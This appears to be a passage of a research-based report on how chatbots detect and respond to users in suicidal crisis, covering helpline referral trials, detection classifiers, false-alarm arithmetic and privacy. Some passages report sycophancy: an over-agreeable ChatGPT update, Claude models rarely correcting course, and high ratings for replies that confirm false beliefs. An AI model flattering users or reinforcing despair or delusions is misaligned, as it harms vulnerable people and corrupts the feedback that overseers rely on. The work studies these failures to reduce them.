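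Users of companion apps, which companies design for friendship or romance, are less likely to get a crisis referral than users of general-purpose chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that general-purpose chatbots gave a referral in 82.9% of trials at the stage of suicidal thoughts and 96.7% at the planning stage. Companion apps gave one in only 5.4% of trials at the stage of suicidal thoughts. They often gave sympathetic replies, which users may well have found comforting.

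### Do people call?

A banner with a crisis hotline number does little good if nobody calls it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research finding that hotlines reduce callers' immediate risk, but that few people use them when a website shows them without context. They also surveyed 53 Americans who had used AI in a mental health crisis. Many had turned to it because they could not reach a professional or, as in Varadarajan's survey, did not want to burden someone.

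Search engines have shown helpline notices for much longer than chatbots have. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined ten months of anonymous Google and Bing searches by people in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Britain and the United States. They found no link between seeing a notice and making fewer searches about suicide later (p = .42). This doesn't show that the notices are useless, because the study was observational and a person might call a helpline and still search again.

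*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports a test of ads offering help on pages where a hotline banner probably already appeared. Many people still engaged with the ads, and a large number called the national hotline from the page the ads led to. The researchers concluded that the banner alone was not enough. Some people seem to pass over one offer of help and accept another a few lines below it.

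#### The Koko trial

The most informative experiment took place on Koko, then an app where anonymous users posted about stressful situations and helped each other think about them differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether answering people's objections to crisis services would get more of them to use one. Morris co-founded Koko.

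In late summer 2017, the app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. Its classifiers, with human moderators reviewing uncertain cases, later flagged posts by 1,580 of them as signs of a possible crisis. All 1,580 received a list of crisis services. The app then asked 775 of them how likely they were to try the services, while the 805 in the control group continued using the app as usual.

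Only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to call. The rest saw a list of reasons for not calling and could tap each one to read a short reply. Someone who feared the police, for example, could read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The most common choice was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police to come (42.5%), thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%), distrust of professionals (19.7%) and not having a phone (13.7%).

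A median of about 11 hours after users saw the list, the app asked whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra prompts said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group (p = .02). By this count, Koko had to show the prompts to about 11 people for one more to use a crisis service.

That is an impressive result for a few sentences of text, but only 41.3% of the flagged users answered the follow-up. If none of the others called, the shares fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and the number of users who must receive the text for one more to call rises to about 23. People at high risk were slightly less likely to answer (p = .06), so the trial may provide the least evidence about the group that matters most. Nobody checked the answers against helpline records.

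It is also unclear which part of the prompts worked. Only the group with the prompts was asked how likely they were to call, and that question alone may have made some of them reconsider. The effect did not depend on which reasons people explored or how many. Because both groups received the list of services, the trial could not measure the list's own effect.

Other results show people failing at individual steps. Of the flagged users, 34.5% said that they were not in crisis themselves, either because the app had made a mistake or because they were writing about someone else. But among those who claimed a mistake and answered the follow-up, 40.7% reported using a crisis service. Some may have been embarrassed, and others may have misjudged their own state. Other users noticed, judged and chose, but did not act. Of those who had said they were "very likely" to use a service, 31% reported that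 they had not.

#### A second trial with a different result

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline tried a similar idea (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*). The trial randomly assigned to two groups 1,222 visitors to the helpline's website who had scored high on a test of suicidal thoughts but did not expect to call. Participants gave their main reason for not calling. One group read advice tailored to that reason, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help. The other read general advice.

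Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the general group, a difference that could easily be chance. The tailored group did rate their likelihood of calling later about 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale. The Koko trial is a reason for caution about such intentions, though it also measured behavior half a day later, while the Dutch trial could count only immediate clicks.

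Of those who finished, 27% chose the most common reason, "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." All of them had just scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, so they were probably misjudging the danger. Koko's researchers had heard a similar reason from earlier users, who believed they weren't really in danger and could manage alone. The researchers left it out of their menu because they had no way of knowing who was wrong and thought that contradicting people might put them off. The Dutch researchers did write a reply to this reason, but on average their tailored replies did not produce more clicks.

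The layout may have mattered more than the wording. At the end of the trial, everyone had to choose between an "exit" button and a "helpline" button, and about a third of each group chose the helpline. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the helpline's self-test go on to its contact page. The comparison is rough because trial volunteers may differ from ordinary visitors, but it fits the evidence on working memory.

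### Reasons not to call that text can't remove

Some people refuse a helpline for reasons that are not misunderstandings. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience a chatbot's refusals when they seek mental health support, said that 988 had checked their location during a past contact. The participant saw this as an invasion of privacy and also worried that police would arrive for a welfare check. Telling this person that such visits are rare would not help much.

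Another participant found standard recommendations infantilizing because they were so obvious. A mental health professional in the same study thought that a bare phone number could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them." The trials did not measure this effect. A person who feels dismissed might ignore the number and stop disclosing their distress, which would leave later safeguards with nothing to detect.

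### Ratings as a safety signal

Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A company can use these ratings to check whether approval drops after a product change, or to train a model. In a common training method, people choose the replies they prefer, a preference model learns to predict those choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Any resulting change comes too late to help the person who gave the rating, but it can affect how the chatbot treats later users in distress.

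People may like replies that are bad for them. Early in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company said afterward that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer at the time.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, or if the user lets the AI make moral judgments, make personal decisions or write personal messages for them. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifications were within one severity level of a human's.

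The most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and immediate safety concerns, was more common, at about one conversation in 300. The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential.

To find out how users felt about such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This result covers everyone who gave ratings, so it doesn't show what people in crisis prefer.

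Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had sent messages Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me." But approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and most of those users still held the beliefs. Someone who thinks their family is spying on them can honestly give a thumbs up to a chatbot that confirms it.

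Ratings only capture harm that users recognize, and acute distress can weaken their ability to notice and judge it. A company that treats high approval as a sign of safety may therefore be most reassured when users have been thoroughly misled. People in the worst crises may not rate anything, which would leave them out of the data.

The two helpline trials give further evidence that user satisfaction can be a poor measure of safety. On Koko, users liked both versions of the app about equally, although the one with prompts led more of them to report using crisis services. In the Dutch trial, people were more satisfied with the tailored advice, although it didn't lead more of them to click. A company that chose between versions by their ratings would have had no reason to prefer Koko's prompts but would have adopted the tailored advice.

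Sharma and colleagues suggest other interpretations of their result. People may have a lasting desire to defer to someone else, rather than a momentary weakness for flattery, and deferring isn't always harmful, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't, though the pattern held in every subject area the researchers examined.

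The researchers also tested whether a standard preference model favors disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt a model into such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. If it favored disempowering replies, they should have become more common among its picks as it had more replies to choose from. Their frequency changed little. Training on preferences may therefore be less harmful than the raw ratings suggest, but selection by the preference model did not reliably reduce disempowering replies on these prompts either.

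### The case for leaving the choice to users

Safeguards that leave the decision to the user can be useful even when detection is poor. A novelist who sees Claude's banner by mistake loses only a second or two, while a mistaken police visit would do much more harm. A company can therefore show a banner on weak evidence, including to people whose distress it would never be confident enough to act on in any other way.

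The banner also lets people decide who finds out about their distress. Anthropic promises that using or ignoring it has no consequences for a user's account, and helplines let callers remain anonymous. In the Koko trial, 42.5% of the people who were unlikely to call were worried about the police. Some of them would presumably have kept quiet if they had thought the app itself could send an officer, and might then have received no help.

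Prompts that cost almost nothing can also be worthwhile even if their effects are small. Koko's prompts raised the use of crisis services by about 4.4 percentage points, even when everyone who did not answer is counted as not having called. If the same held for 100,000 flagged chatbot users, about 4,400 more would contact a service. Most would still not contact one, so a company could not treat the prompts as sufficient protection.

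People in milder distress can often manage the remaining steps themselves. In the experiments on stress, participants had almost no loss of working memory on easy tasks, and tapping a number on a screen is easy for someone who already wants to call. Of the Koko users who said they were very likely to use a service and who answered the follow-up, 69% reported that they had used one. The app had not shown these users any of the extra messages, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to add a step before the help they had already decided to seek.

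## Detecting distress from the conversation

A company that wants to act before a distressed user asks for help has to detect signs of distress in the conversation. Its software reads some of the conversation, scores it for risk, checks the cases that score high, and uses the result to show a banner, guide the chatbot's reply or alert a member of staff. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* notes that OpenAI doesn't explain in detail how it flags conversations. A research review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describes studies of real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots as "virtually nonexistent." Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from health technology companies that tested their own software, usually on simulated conversations.

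### How much the software reads

The simplest detector reads one message at a time. This is fast, but the meaning of a message can depend on what came before it. "I've made my decision and I feel calm" is good news from someone choosing between two jobs, but alarming from someone who wrote about suicide ten minutes earlier. The software needs the rest of the conversation to tell these cases apart.

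*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that researchers at Sword Health, a digital health company, built to detect risk in conversations. It labels each new user message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others, taking into account every earlier turn. The safe label covers many things that sound worrying out of context, such as depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, or the metaphor "I'm drowning in work." Because crises are rare in real conversations, the researchers trained the classifier on simulated conversations in which one language model played a patient and another played a therapist.

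The classifier produces a probability, so the company has to choose the threshold at which it flags a message. A low threshold gives high sensitivity (the share of at-risk cases that the classifier flags) but low specificity (the share of cases without risk that it leaves unflagged).

To test the classifier, ten psychologists played patients in chats with a language model, and three others labeled 1,134 of the patients' messages. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger of the classifier's two versions wrongly flagged 3.1% of the safe ones. The best general-purpose tool in the comparison, Meta's Llama Guard 3, wrongly flagged 6.6%. Only about 42 of the messages were unsafe, so the 90% figure is based on very few cases.

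A detector's error rate per message also looks better than its error rate per conversation. The test conversations averaged about 17 user messages. If each safe message had an independent 3.1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with 17 safe messages would have a 41% chance of at least one (1 − 0.969¹⁷). Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. Even so, a company that acts on the first flag will probably act wrongly in far more than 3.1% of safe conversations.

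### Notes that carry over to later conversations

Some warning signs are recognizable only across several conversations. A user might write on Monday that life isn't worth living, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask a practical question about medication. Sword's classifier would assess Thursday's chat without Monday's message, and Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss patterns that build up gradually.

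In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are temporary notes that ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which are separate from the general memory that personalizes ChatGPT's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should use it.

OpenAI tested the change on difficult conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. When the signs were spread over separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, where the model needs no notes from earlier ones, the updated model's safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to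 others.

The size of these gains is hard to judge because OpenAI published no starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave seven failures in ten cases, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave one.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying because an error in a note can affect several later conversations. If a note attributes a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist who wrote them, ChatGPT may respond cautiously when the novelist next asks about painkillers. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so the notes apparently don't make everyday chats worse. That comparison doesn't measure how often notes are written about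 people who were never at risk.

### Sword Health's three-step system

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, added two more steps to a revised version of the Sword classifier. The system works outside the model that writes the replies, so a company can put it around a chatbot without retraining the chatbot. It handles each message from the user as follows:

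1. The small classifier reads the message together with all earlier turns and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. The researchers tuned it to miss as little as possible, at the cost of more false alarms. If it labels the message safe, the chatbot replies as usual.
2. If the classifier flags the message, a larger model, GPT-5-chat, checks the flag against a written policy. This "pass-gate" looks for current risk and rejects flags caused by exaggeration, academic discussion or an account of something in the past.
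3. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the system adds instructions to the replying model's prompt. They tell it to acknowledge what the user said, ask for clarification if the danger is unclear, and recommend help that fits the type of risk. The system keeps track of the state of the conversation so that the guidance continues on later turns without starting over each time.

The classifier might flag "this deadline is killing me", but the pass-gate should reject the flag. If a user has been describing hopelessness and then writes "they'd be better off without me", the classifier should flag the message and the pass-gate should accept the flag. The chatbot's next reply would then follow the crisis guidance.

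Running the small classifier first saves computing time. It can clear most messages and leave only the doubtful ones for the large reasoning model, which would be slow and expensive to run on every message.

#### How well it detected risk

The researchers created 200 fictional patients, based on mental health posts from Reddit, and had a language model play each one in conversations with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open-source Qwen3.5-27B. This produced 662 conversations, some with the safety system on and some with it off. Five licensed psychologists rated them without knowing that the study compared two versions. The researchers counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist saw risk in it, which was true of 499 conversations.

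The detection results come from the 400 conversations with the system on. It flagged 243 of the 264 risky conversations (sensitivity 0.92) and raised false alarms in about 20 of the 136 safe ones (specificity 0.85).

Those false alarms all concerned harm to others rather than self-harm, so the figure of 0.85 understates the system's specificity for suicide risk. But with only 136 safe conversations tested, the true rate of false self-harm alarms could still plausibly be as high as about 2%.

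The system was much worse at identifying the exact messages that showed risk. For single messages, its sensitivity was 0.57 and its specificity was 0.96. Areias and colleagues also compared when the system and the psychologists first detected risk in the 264 risky conversations.

| System's first flag | Share of risky conversations |
|---|---|
| Earlier than the psychologists | 1.9% |
| At the same message | 55.3% |
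| One turn late | 14.0% |
| Two or more turns late | 20.8% |
| Never | 8.0% |

The psychologists often disagreed about timing too. Where at least two of them saw risk, they first saw it at the same message in only 61.3% of conversations. The comparison also measured delay from whichever psychologist noticed risk first, which makes any detector look slow. Still, if a flag comes two turns late, the chatbot has already replied twice without guidance. In a ten-minute crisis like those Deisenhammer's patients recalled, two replies could take up much of the time available.

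#### Whether it changed the replies

The psychologists also judged whether the chatbot's response matched the danger. With the system, the estimated chance of proper escalation rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. Without it, the usual failure was a response that recognized the problem but did too little about it. The improvement for GPT-5-chat is uncertain, with a plausible range of 7 to 50 percentage points, while the range for Qwen is 39 to 74.

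The comparison mostly covers conversations the system had already flagged. When it flagged nothing, the versions with and without it were identical, and the researchers removed the duplicates. They also rated escalation only in risky conversations, so the study doesn't show how a false alarm affects someone who was just venting about work.

Nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, which sponsored the study, and the tenth has received an honorarium from the company. They published the conversations, and psychologists from outside the company rated them. Even so, a test of real conversations by people with no stake in the product would be much stronger evidence. I would also want to see the system tested on finished consumer chatbots, since the two models here lacked those products' extra safeguards.

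### A specialist filter and two general ones

Software built to detect mental health crises can catch many that general moderation tools miss, although the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter made by Verily, a health technology company. The filter reads each message on its own and looks for eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis and abuse. The study compared it with moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them involving a crisis, and on 794 messages written by people.

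| Tool | Sensitivity, simulated | Specificity, simulated | Sensitivity, human-written | Specificity, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

OpenAI's tool missed 523 of 900 crises in the simulated messages, partly because it wasn't designed for some of the categories, such as neglect and psychosis. For suicide, it caught 67.5% of messages and Verily's filter caught 94.4%, a smaller gap than across all categories.

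The simulated test was also fairly easy. About 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger directly, and the non-crisis messages were about routine matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. On the human-written messages, the Verily filter's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1% and was no longer clearly different from the other tools' rates. The filter's makers work for Verily and own shares in it, but they reported this increase and concluded that people should review the filter's alerts.

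### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few users are at risk. The share of flagged cases that are truly at risk is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on how common the risk is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A detector's precision is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 per million. A detector with Sword's sensitivity of 0.92 would flag 1,380 of them and miss 120. The number of false alarms would depend on its specificity among the other 998,500 users.

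| Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False alarms per million users | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,380 | 149,775 | 0.9% |
| 0.98 | 1,380 | 19,970 | 6.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,380 | about 1,000 | 58% |

Even at a specificity of 0.98, more than nine flags in ten would be wrong. Across 900 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 19 million people a week. A company could show all of them a banner, but its staff could hardly read all their conversations. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag, so choosing the threshold is partly an ethical question.

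Even if the detector caught every at-risk user, with specificity still at 0.98, the share of flagged users who are at risk (PPV) would rise only from 6.5% to 7.0%. Users who are not at risk far outnumber those who are, so they would still account for most of the flags.

#### Why the studies look better

In the Sword study, 92% of flagged conversations were truly risky, a much higher share than in the table's first row, because 66% of the tested conversations contained risk. The sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, and putting 0.66 into the formula instead of 0.0015 gives 92%. Researchers have good reason to include many risky conversations, since a realistic sample of 400 would probably contain none or one. But the resulting PPV applies only to a population with the same share of risky conversations.

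Nelson and colleagues made similar projections for the Verily filter. If 0.5% of messages were crises, its PPV would be 38% at its specificity on simulated messages, but only 3.4% at its specificity on human-written ones. OpenAI's tool had a higher projected PPV on the simulated messages, 68%, despite missing more than half of the crises. A company that compared detectors only by PPV could therefore choose one that misses most crises.

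*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). A language model that the researchers used to audit conversations flagged all six, but with so few cases, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%. It also flagged five conversations that contained no such risk, so only 54.5% of its flags were correct, even though its specificity was 99.2%. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only about 15% of flags were correct.

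#### Ordinary traffic may be easier or harder

A detector's specificity may be higher on a general chatbot than in these tests, because most people are asking about things like recipes or spreadsheets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of users who are not at risk discuss nothing that resembles distress, and that the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them and 15% of the rest. Its overall specificity would be about 99.2%, far above the Sword figure, even though it was no better at judging difficult conversations.

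General traffic also includes murder mysteries, song lyrics and history homework, which a test made up of mental health conversations may barely cover. Repeated use also increases the chance of a false alarm. If a detector has a specificity of 0.999 per conversation and someone has ten conversations a week, the weekly specificity per person is about 0.99, assuming independent errors, and PPV drops from 58% to about 12%. Companies should therefore state whether the accuracy figures they publish are per message, per conversation or per person.

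A second check can remove many false alarms. On human-written messages from NVIDIA's dataset, Sword's pass-gate raised specificity from 0.900 to 0.984 and lowered sensitivity only from 0.888 to 0.877. At a prevalence of 0.15%, this would raise PPV from 1.3% to 7.6%. On Reddit posts, specificity rose only from 0.925 to 0.941, and PPV would rise from 1.8% to 2.2%. The second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but both may well misclassify an ambiguous post.

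Some people counted as false alarms may still need help. The 0.15% leaves out vaguer suicidal thoughts, so someone flagged for having them would count as a false alarm in the table. A gentle question might help that person, though a call to emergency services would probably be excessive. A detector can allow for this by using more than two levels. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, uses three: no issue, show resources and continue the conversation, and block the normal reply.

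### Hints, stories and private codes

People often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, by apologizing for being a burden or asking who would look after the dog. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize indirect cues, a company spokesperson told NPR (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). But *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that in simulations, chatbots often miss risk when young people use indirect or ambiguous language or spread the signs over several messages. An open-source detector from the Canadian AI institute Mila had near-perfect results on 1,200 synthetic examples, according to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, but caught only about 89% of a smaller set of indirect and coded cases.

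Slang changes quickly, and people use some of it to get past moderation. Common substitutes such as "unalive" are easy to add to training data, and about 9% of Verily's simulated crisis messages used slang or masked wording. Private codes are much harder to cover. One Ash user had explained a code in which shapes stood for things such as suicidal thoughts and colors for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot recognized the meaning and offered crisis resources.

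That case is a good argument for having both the classifier and the replying model look for danger. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 Ash conversations. Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those. Partway through, the team had to raise the threshold for human review because the first batch produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share data for research, and they may write more openly than others.

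Fiction is hard to interpret because the same scene can be a novelist's work or a disguised confession. Claude's banner can appear for either, and Anthropic explains in its protocol on suicide and self-harm that its detection also covers requests for advice on helping someone else. Such broad detection works for a banner that people can close, but it would be a poor basis for alerting a user's family.

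Little of this evidence covers languages other than English. Verily's messages were all in English, and Sword's psychologists were all based in the United States. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* describes simulated users that researchers in Singapore designed for a setting that includes English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local colloquial variety of English. The researchers caution that models trained mainly for American or European users may respond differently to such language. A detector could have high average accuracy and still miss many people who switch between languages within a sentence.

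Voice conversations add another difficulty, which Sword's and Verily's text-only tests did not cover. If software turns speech into text before scoring it, the detector misses crying, long pauses and a flat tone of voice, so it can't tell a calm "I'm fine" from a tearful one. Analyzing the sound might recover some of these signs, but users might find it more intrusive.

### The privacy objection

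To find 1,500 people in a million, a company has to scan the conversations of all million. Many users don't expect this. Storyboard18 reports that people who had thought their chats were private were rattled to learn that OpenAI's staff could review conversations flagged for potential violence and share urgent cases with the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. A user who doesn't know this may still decide not to mention self-harm.

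A reasonable defense of automatic scanning is that a chatbot must process a message to answer it, so the scan doesn't reveal the text to any additional person. This defense doesn't cover what happens after the scan flags a conversation, when staff may read it or the company may store a note about it.

Stored records can reach people the user never had in mind. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations. Later that year, the New York Times demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). A safety summary contains much less text than a full chat log, but it puts the most sensitive fact in one short note, where it is easier to find and misuse.

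A company can avoid some of this risk by deleting data as soon as it has checked it. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that combines safety monitoring with immediate deletion. However, OpenAI designed it for business customers and developers. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that data settings for ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans remain the same.

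Deleting conversations immediately would also make it impossible to connect Monday's remark with Thursday's question. Axios reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument about security and considers stored logs essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Safety summaries are a compromise between keeping everything and keeping nothing. When OpenAI announced them, it didn't specify how long the summaries last or offer users a way to see and correct them.

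False alarms make the storage problem worse. If every flag produced a note, a detector with a specificity of 0.98 would create about 20,000 notes per million users about people who weren't at risk, and fewer than 1,400 about people who were. A company could let a weak flag affect only the current conversation and store a note only when the evidence is stronger. This would protect many people from a mistaken record but also discard some of the weak signs that safety summaries are supposed to connect.

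## How the chatbot's replies should change

After a company's software detects distress, the chatbot still has to reply. In the Sword Health study, instructions added at this point made two models much more likely to escalate properly. The instructions should be based on what helps a person who may be unable to weigh options. Crisis workers had to consider how to help such people long before chatbots existed.

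### When the helper takes the lead

Crisis workers usually become more directive as a person becomes less able to act. In their textbook *Crisis Intervention Strategies*, Richard James and Burl Gilliland describe three approaches. A nondirective worker mostly listens while the client decides what to do. A collaborative worker makes a plan with the client. A directive worker temporarily takes charge and tells the client what to do. To choose among these approaches, workers can use Rick Myer's triage method, in which they rate how badly the crisis has affected the client's emotions, behavior and thinking, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A higher total calls for more direction.

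Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, applies a similar idea to chatbots in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). She describes overwhelming suicidal urges as tunnel vision, in which people want relief and struggle to solve problems or remember getting through earlier crises. She thinks a chatbot should first find out how urgent the danger is, then steer the user toward other people, more firmly as distress increases. For an acute crisis, she suggests opening with "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes" and offering to connect the user with 988. Her advice draws on clinical work and her own experience of suicidal thoughts, but she cites no trial of this wording.

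Research on helplines supports an active role for the helper, though not necessarily a commanding one. In a 2007 study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, observers listened silently to calls to American crisis lines. Across 1,431 crisis calls, callers tended to improve more when the helper showed empathy and respect and worked through the problem with them. Active listening, such as restating what the caller had said, was not associated with better outcomes. This should concern chatbot makers, because language models easily restate feelings. But the study was observational, and helpers may have collaborated more with callers who were already able to collaborate.

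A chatbot should therefore take the lead only as far as the user needs it to. Someone who can still make a plan may do better making it with the chatbot, and may resent being told what to do. A chatbot that reads only text also has less information for judging that need than Myer's triage worker, who can hear or see the client.

### Asking directly about suicide

Chatbots now notice most signs of suicide risk in tests, but they often fail to ask about them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues examined 90 simulated conversations between language models playing users and three general-purpose chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Three clinicians rated each conversation. They faulted the chatbot for missing a possible sign of risk in only 1.5% of their ratings, but in 53.3% they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot never established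 whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found a similar weakness. It evaluated 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in instructions and reasoning settings. Each configuration talked with the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. On a scale from 0 to 100, the configurations averaged 99.8 for clinical judgment but 79.9 for exploring risk, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

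Without asking, a chatbot can't tell whether "I can't do this anymore" refers to a job, a marriage or staying alive. If it guesses, it may send a crisis number to someone who wants help with a resignation letter, or breathing exercises to someone who has a suicide plan.

A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no study in which asking about suicide led to a significant increase in suicidal thoughts, although some people worry that the question could put the idea into someone's head. In those studies people asked the question, but there is no obvious reason why it would be more dangerous coming from a chatbot. However, under the scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues used, a chatbot loses points for repeating safety questions when there is no sign of increased risk.

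### One next step

Suppose a user writes "I can't do this anymore" at one in the morning. A chatbot could express sympathy and then suggest calling 988, texting a friend, trying a breathing exercise, writing in a journal, going for a walk and looking for a therapist. All six suggestions are reasonable, but the user has to read them, compare them and pick one.

A more directive chatbot could write, "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If the user says yes, it could ask whether someone they trust is nearby. If the user replies that their sister is asleep down the hall, the next message could be, "Please go and wake her now. You can show her this chat if it's hard to say out loud."

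The second chatbot makes most of the judgments and choices, and the user only has to give short answers, though they still have to get up and knock on a door. The chatbot asks for only one thing per message, which suits a person whose working memory is nearly full.

A chatbot that suggests a single step instead of a list of options can suggest the wrong one. For example, it might suggest calling a sister whom the user is afraid of, when a list would at least have offered something else. The chatbot therefore has to ask the user who feels safe before it names anyone, and it needs one alternative ready, such as starting a call to 988.

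Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, still gave longer and more detailed replies than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations, which are about making risky behavior less dangerous. Bentley and colleagues used a scoring guide that also penalizes chatbots for overwhelming users with resources.

### Staying without agreeing

A chatbot can keep talking with someone while it refers them to a helpline. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) base this advice on programs that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to recognize a crisis, calm the person and connect them with help. They also suggest that a chatbot could help the user practice a call to a crisis line. This would ease one difficulty with Claude's banner, which is that users have to explain everything again to a stranger.

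Staying in the conversation is useful only if the chatbot doesn't reinforce the user's despair or delusions. If someone writes that their family would be better off without them, the chatbot can acknowledge how painful that feels without treating it as a fact. OpenAI gives the example of a person who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. Responding with curiosity may encourage the belief, so OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest first.

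Anthropic's 2025 results suggest that chatbots have difficulty changing course after agreeing too much. Anthropic had its models continue, from the middle, older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The company had not selected conversations that had clearly gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushback, though testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. A company that makes its chatbot warmer may therefore make it worse at disagreeing with someone in despair.

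### Training, instructions and routing

Companies mainly change replies in three ways: they train the model differently, give it different instructions, or send some conversations to another model.

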